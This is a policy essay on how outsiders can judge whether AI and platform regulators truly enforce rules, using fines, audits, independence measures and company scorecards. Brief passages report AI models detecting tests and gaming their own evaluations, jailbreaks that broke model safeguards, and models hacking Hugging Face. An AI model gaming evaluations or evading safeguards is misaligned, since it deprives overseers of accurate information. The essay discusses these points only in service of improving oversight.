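An earlier TikTok case was quicker still. In April 2024 the company launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission, worried that the rewards would be addictive, opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend them. TikTok withdrew the rewards within days, and in August, 105 days after the case began, it promised not to bring them back. TikTok was not fined, so a count of fines would leave out the clearest change of conduct in the DSA's early record.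 The concession was easy to make, though, because the scheme was new and TikTok's main business did not depend on it.

X resisted by closing the Commission's advertising account on the platform and, in February 2026, asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The American government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The Commission nevertheless opened another case against X in January 2026, over its chatbot Grok. The new case is better evidence of the Commission's willingness to enforce the law than the size of the fine, which X's owner, Elon Musk, could easily afford.

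The DSA unit opened its first case 115 days after the duties took effect. The AI Office reached 115 days in late November 2026 without opening one. A difference of a few weeks means little, particularly because an AI company's internal tests are hidden, while anyone can look at a social network. If the AI Office follows the DSA unit's timeline, its first fine would come in 2028, too late to affect the models concerned. Early commitments may therefore matter more in AI than they have for platforms.

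Few fines can also mean that a regulator is doing nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that two regulators each ask 40 companies to correct a fault, and after a year neither has fined anybody. At the first, 36 companies agree and the regulator opens cases against the four that refuse. At the second, 25 agree and the regulator takes no action against the other 15. Both regulators can truthfully report that most companies cooperated and that they issued no fines.

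The difference is what happens when a company refuses a request. One regulator took a further step after all four refusals, the other after none of 15. A regulator could publish how many requests it made, how many companies refused and what it did next, without naming them. It would also need to check back with some of the companies that agreed, because agreeing is easy and the fault may remain. If a regulator claims to persuade companies but has no record of refusals or follow-up checks, outsiders have little reason to believe it.

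### Conditions the studies share

The cases differ in almost everything except that each began with a rule that people could ignore.

| Rule | Who could check conduct | Cost of ignoring the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care codes | Researchers, later, from public emissions data | Almost none | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Clean Air Act promises | Government inspectors | Legal penalties | Plants kept promises more often where inspectors watched closely |
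| Human rights treaties | Advocacy groups with local members | Bad publicity | Less repression in states with more links to such groups |
| Company diversity measures | A named officer or committee, and federal reviewers at contractors | For contractors, trouble with the government | Broadest gains where somebody was responsible |
| Budget formula | New staff who understood it | None from outside | The agency began to use the formula |
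| School accountability policy | The new principal | The principal's disapproval | Teachers changed how they worked, amid turmoil |

Wherever conduct improved, someone who wanted the rule to work could see whether people were following it. Responsible Care had no such person in its early years, because chief executives graded their own companies and the association did little with the grades. Advocacy groups, a diversity officer and newly hired budget staff all filled this role in other cases, so the checker did not have to be a regulator.

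A formal penalty seems to be less essential than access. People in the budget agency changed their conduct with no outside penalty, and governments in the human rights study changed theirs under nothing stronger than bad publicity. But both had some reason to respond to colleagues or critics. The Clean Air Act results suggest that when a company gains a great deal by ignoring a rule and does not mind criticism, promises and persuasion will fail and a penalty will be needed.

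The studies also agree that formal adoption, whether through membership, ratification or training courses, was easy and was a poor predictor of better conduct. In the chemical industry, worse polluters were more likely to join, so a long list of signatories might even include a disproportionate number of companies with something to hide.

None of these researchers could assign the conditions at random. Organisations that let a checker in may have been about to improve anyway, which would make checkers look more effective than they are. Researchers also tend to write about agencies where recoupling has happened rather than those that kept a formula for show, so recoupling is probably rarer than the two case studies suggest.

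## How outsiders can test whether enforcement is real

Reporters and members of parliament rarely see a regulator at work, so they have to judge it by what it publishes and by what courts, companies and auditors record about it. Evidence of enforcement is informative only if a regulator that merely wanted to look active would be unlikely to generate it.

### What a sign is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks a regulator is equally likely to be enforcing its rules or only signalling that it does. The regulator then publishes a detailed framework for supervising companies. An enforcing regulator would publish one 95% of the time, and a signalling regulator 90% of the time, because a framework takes only a few months to draft and provokes no opposition. The chance that the regulator is enforcing its rules therefore rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about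 51%.

A published fine that a powerful company has paid is much better evidence of enforcement. If a regulator that enforces its rules would have obtained such a fine by now 50% of the time, and one that is only signalling 5% of the time, the fine raises the estimated probability that the regulator is enforcing from 50% to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91%. The absence of a fine lowers it only to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%, because half the time an enforcing regulator wouldn't have obtained one either.

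The absence of a fine is even weaker evidence when the body is new. In its first year, a regulator that really enforces might have a 5% chance of collecting a large fine, and one that is only signalling would have almost none. Finding no fine would then lower the estimated probability that enforcement is real only from 50% to about 49%.

Weak signs also add up slowly. Ten independent documents, each as uninformative as the framework, would raise the estimate to about 63%. Such documents are rarely independent, since the same communications team may have written all ten.

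The estimate after a fine depends on the assumed 5% chance that a signalling regulator would fine a large company. If that chance were 15%, because such a regulator might fine one company for show, the estimate would be 77% instead of 91%. An outsider should therefore ask how difficult the sign was for the regulator to produce. The calculation also does not distinguish a regulator that exists for show from one that lacks money, since neither collects large fines.

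Outsiders can test enforcement better with evidence that the body under test does not control. Burnat and Davidson make this argument for independent audits, incident reports to regulators and liability for actual harm, because a developer cannot weaken any of them by being less open. Similarly, a court file or a treasury account is better evidence about a regulator than its own annual report.

### A test for each step

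| Step | Test | Where to look | How a body could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Do two people working separately agree on whether a company broke it? | The law or framework, with earlier versions | Be precise only about trivial duties |
| Legal power | Can the body compel access, and has it done so? | Statutes, published decisions, court records | Advertise a power that it never uses |
| Staff and money | Technical staff per supervised company; budget spent against budget promised | Accounts, job advertisements, answers to parliament | Call generalists "technical"; spend the money on events |
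| Access to information | How much evidence comes from sources other than the company? | Case files, audit reports | Collect documents that nobody reads |
| Detection | Share of cases the body opens itself; unfavourable findings it publishes | Case registers, technical reports | Open many small cases; criticise only weak or foreign companies |
| Decision | Time from opening a case to deciding it | Case registers | Drop hard cases or start the clock late |
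| Sanction | Fines collected against fines imposed | Treasury accounts, court records | Fine small organisations that pay quickly |
| Changed conduct | The same measure before and after, compared with companies outside the rule | Independent tests, public data | Choose a measure that companies already meet |

Outsiders can compare an institution's hiring with its promises. Seven months after its deadline, the EU AI Office had gained about 20 staff on net, 57% of its recruitment target. The shortfall suggests slow recruitment, but some staff also left, so the office may have hired more people than the net figure.

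Average time to decision can mislead if it leaves out open cases. Suppose a regulator opens ten cases, closes eight easy ones in six months each, and still has two hard ones open after five years. Its average time to decision is six months. Counting the open cases at their current age raises the average to 1.4 years, and it will keep rising while they stay open. The hard cases are usually the ones against powerful companies, so an outsider should ask for the age of every open case.

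Outsiders can check what share of fines a regulator has collected, by value as well as by number. By April 2026, Ireland's data protection authority had collected 21 of the 35 fines on its list (60%), but only about 0.5% of their total value, because most of the money from fines on large companies had not been collected.

Unfavourable findings are most informative when they concern a company whose cooperation the testing body needs. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's statement. Publishing the finding was a sign of independence because it risked OpenAI's cooperation, but it also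 revealed a limit on the institute's access. A government body risks much less when it evaluates a foreign rival, as the American testing centre did in its report on China's DeepSeek.

### Inspecting the inspector

The best way to test an inspector is to send a second one, unannounced, to measure the same thing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this over two years in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

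Gujarat's dirtiest plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Under the rules, an auditor caught cheating could lose its licence, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors probably did not take them.

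The experiment covered 473 plants. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a technical agency repeat a fifth of their readings without warning. In the second year they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. Towards the end they made the same surprise checks on some of the other plants, which still chose their own auditors.

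Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a report. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. In practice, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which may explain why those plants responded.

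The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. The Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in 2015, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

A regulator with few staff could learn a lot about its auditors by rechecking a fifth of their readings. If an auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit would be 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

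Outsiders can look for two of the clues from Gujarat without entering a plant. The first is a price too low to cover competent testing. Similarly, an auditor who spends three days on an AI company's audit cannot have done tests that take three weeks. The second is a cluster of results just on the safe side of a limit. Dozens of such results from many companies would be hard to explain by chance, though a single one, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures against a threshold of 2, proves nothing.

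The White House Accord asks each signatory to engage an outside auditor by the end of December. Unless the contracts provide otherwise, the companies will choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. It would be useful to know whether anyone repeats a sample of the auditors' tests.

Repeat inspections will be harder for AI models than for chimneys, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure can restore oversight of simple tools, such as software that scores defendants for judges, but becomes ineffective for models that can game their own evaluations. Rost was the only rater of the six governance arrangements studied and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. An inspector could partly avoid the problem of test detection by sampling records of a model's ordinary use, but the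 company would have to hand them over, and they raise privacy concerns.

### Complaints, thresholds and insiders

Outsiders can use a test complaint to check whether a regulator responds to information. The New York State Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about hiring software, and most never reached the right department. Outsiders could run a larger test by sending one well-documented complaint about a chatbot to the responsible authority in each of the EU's 27 member states. They would record whether an authority existed, how soon it replied and what it had done after six months. The last item matters most, because a regulator can reply promptly and do nothing else. The complaint should be genuine, because a false one would waste investigators' time.

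Outsiders can compare companies that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not. Local Law 144, for example, applies in New York City but not in nearby New Jersey. If employers of similar size, hiring for similar jobs, told applicants about screening software equally often in both places, the law would probably be having little effect. The comparison would be unreliable if many employers followed one policy in both places. Such a comparison is barely possible for AI developers, because too few have revenues close to the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties begin.

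Companies can also avoid a rule by staying below its threshold, for example by splitting a business. This would reduce the rule's reach, but it would also be good evidence that they expected enforcement, since few companies would pay lawyers to escape a rule that nobody applied.

Employees can see things that neither method reveals. The existence of a whistleblower channel is weak evidence of enforcement, since a web form is easy to set up. Better evidence would be how many reports arrived, how many led the regulator to question the company, and whether the people who reported kept their jobs. A channel with no reports may mean that there are no problems, that staff do not know about it, or that they are afraid to use it. A staff survey by someone outside the company could help distinguish these explanations. The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous channel since November 2025, and it could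 publish the first two figures without identifying anyone.

### Who can remove the regulator

A regulator's willingness to fine a powerful company depends partly on whether politicians can punish it for doing so. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe two ways to measure a regulator's independence. Gilardi's index of formal independence scores the legal rules on the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, who can overturn the regulator's decisions and where its money comes from. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, measured independence in practice, using indicators that include how often people move between the regulator and politics or industry, whether politicians influence its budget, and whether its nominations follow party lines.

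Among 16 European regulators, formal independence explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent.

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) used a simpler measure that outsiders could copy. They collected the dates in office of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, mostly from press releases and newspapers. They calculated how quickly heads changed and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. Frequent replacements soon after a new government takes office suggest that the government of the day controls the post.

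Hanretty and Koop found that formal independence had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. The strength of the rule of law had by far the largest effect. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was close to zero, and the link appeared only after they allowed for differences between countries. It also weakened, to just short of the loosest usual level of significance, when they counted replacements within nine or twelve months instead of six. So outsiders can infer little from a statute that promises independence unless they know something about the country.

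A checklist can also count the wrong clauses. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, which covered 175 regulators worldwide, criticised the existing indices of independence. Their later study dropped the question of who appoints a regulator's head because the answer did not fit with the other signs of independence.

Length of service is an imperfect test of independence, because a head may keep the job by being independent or by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 heads who had served twelve years or more and concluded that obedience was unlikely to explain their long service. In the European sample, turnover averaged 0.19 a year, or roughly one new head every five years. The American AI testing centre, by contrast, lost two directors within months in 2026.

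*Who's behind the wheel?* examines 12 internet regulators and argues that their autonomy from business depends on a combination of formal rules, policy complexity, media attention and the agency's age. AI regulators are new and work on very complex matters, so a good statute alone may not be enough to keep them independent of companies.

An independent regulator can still do its job badly. Gilardi and Maggetti write that Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent both on paper and in practice. But it took much of the blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

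### What company scorecards measure

Several organisations now grade AI companies, and the grades help people who cannot read every policy. One of the broadest assessments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition came out in July.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Most of the evidence was public, and the companies could add to it by answering 35 questions. Seven experts then graded each company in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades by area and then across areas.

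| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But the answers also give reviewers more to credit, and answering is one of the 37 indicators, so the index partly measures willingness to answer. The AGILE Index has a similar weakness, since countries score higher on it for having laws.

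The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim, or easily tell poor practice from poor transparency. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they scored the 2023 White House pledges. The institute's index does not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies publish so little about it. The institute also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The 0.01 difference between the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud surely means nothing, and larger differences may not mean much either.

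The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and before METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, also signed the November letter urging the EU to verify developers' declarations. At least part of the panel therefore holds firm views on regulation, which is hard to avoid in a field with few experts.

The index is better at showing changes over time, because it appears twice a year and shares 35 indicators with the previous edition. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this its main point. A company gains little publicity from weakening a promise, so a retreat is more informative than a new framework.

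In the index, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the reviewers judged that the company undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids people to criticise the company. Investigative journalists supplied some of the evidence of practices that companies had not disclosed, and without such reporting a scorecard mostly assesses documents.

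Other projects show how much depends on what graders examine. The AI Agent Index covers 1,350 fields of information about 30 AI agents, and its researchers found that developers disclosed much more about capabilities than about safety, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards directly and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Readers would not have expected Gemini's result from Google DeepMind's third place among nine companies. A company cannot pass a test like this with a well-written policy, although the test covers only one kind of safeguard on one date.

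### What secrecy can hide

Regulators and testers have sound reasons to keep some things confidential. Publishing details of a flaw before the developer fixes it helps attackers, companies have trade secrets, and an early announcement can spoil an investigation. But outsiders can't tell from silence alone whether a body is doing excellent work or nothing, because it could cite confidentiality just as easily in either case.

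Secrecy weakens the evidence in the earlier calculation. Suppose half of all sanctions against powerful companies stay confidential, for both kinds of regulator. The chance of a public sanction is then 25% for an enforcing regulator and 2.5% for a signalling one. A public sanction still raises the estimated probability that the regulator is enforcing to 91%. But if there is none, the estimate falls only to about 43%, compared with 34% if every sanction were public. Outsiders therefore have less reason either to criticise or to trust a regulator with no public sanctions.

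Outsiders can check whether an institution keeps more secret than its stated reason justifies. The Commission would not say when OpenAI's incident report arrived, although the date could hardly be a trade secret, even if the report might contain some. Institutions can usually publish totals, dates and the number of refusals safely, and one that withholds even these weakens its case for secrecy.

The alternative is for a trusted body to inspect enforcement on the public's behalf. The Comptroller's staff could compare New York's enforcement with their own review because their office had the right to audit the department. National audit offices and parliamentary committees can do similar work, sometimes in private session, and publish only their conclusions. METR plays a comparable role at Anthropic, but the company decides what METR may see and publish. These reviewers need their own technical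 staff, or they will only confirm that the files exist.

### The tests applied to three AI bodies

| Test | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel access | Yes, since August 2026; no known evaluation under it | None | None |
| Technical capacity | 38 in the safety team, nearly five for each of eight large developers | More than 100 technical staff | Very small; $10 million a year |
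| Starts work without a complaint | Yes; first formal requests after three weeks | Yes, but developers choose what to share | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| Decisions and fines | None after four months | No power to make or impose them | No power to make or impose them |
| Unfavourable findings published | None so far | Yes, on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Public reports paused since June 2026 |
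| Insulation from politicians | Part of the Commission | Inside a ministry; interim director | Two directors left within months; staff asked to report to the White House |
| Visible change in companies' conduct | None yet | Developers fixed faults it found; effect on releases unclear | Not public |

The fact that the EU's AI Office has issued no fines after four months means little, as in the example of the new regulator. Its early requests are better evidence. If an enforcing office would send formal requests within a month 80% of the time and a signalling one 40% of the time, the requests raise the probability that enforcement is real from 50% to 67%. The 80% and 40% are guesses, and someone who thinks any office would have sent a few letters should raise their estimate less. The office's first evaluation of a model against a developer's wishes would be much stronger evidence.

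The British institute does well on the tests that apply to it, especially because it has published findings that a body set up for show would probably have withheld. The tests for decisions and fines do not apply to it, so its record is no evidence that anyone would stop a developer that ignored a warning.

The American centre is the hardest to judge. Its long pause in publication, rapid changes of director and closer White House supervision could reflect a government losing interest in independent testing, or a move towards classified work on cyberattacks, which the June order requires and outsiders cannot see. The second explanation would become more plausible if reports on American models resumed, including unflattering ones. A congressional audit could settle more, because auditors with clearance could count the models the government had tested and check what happened after a bad result.
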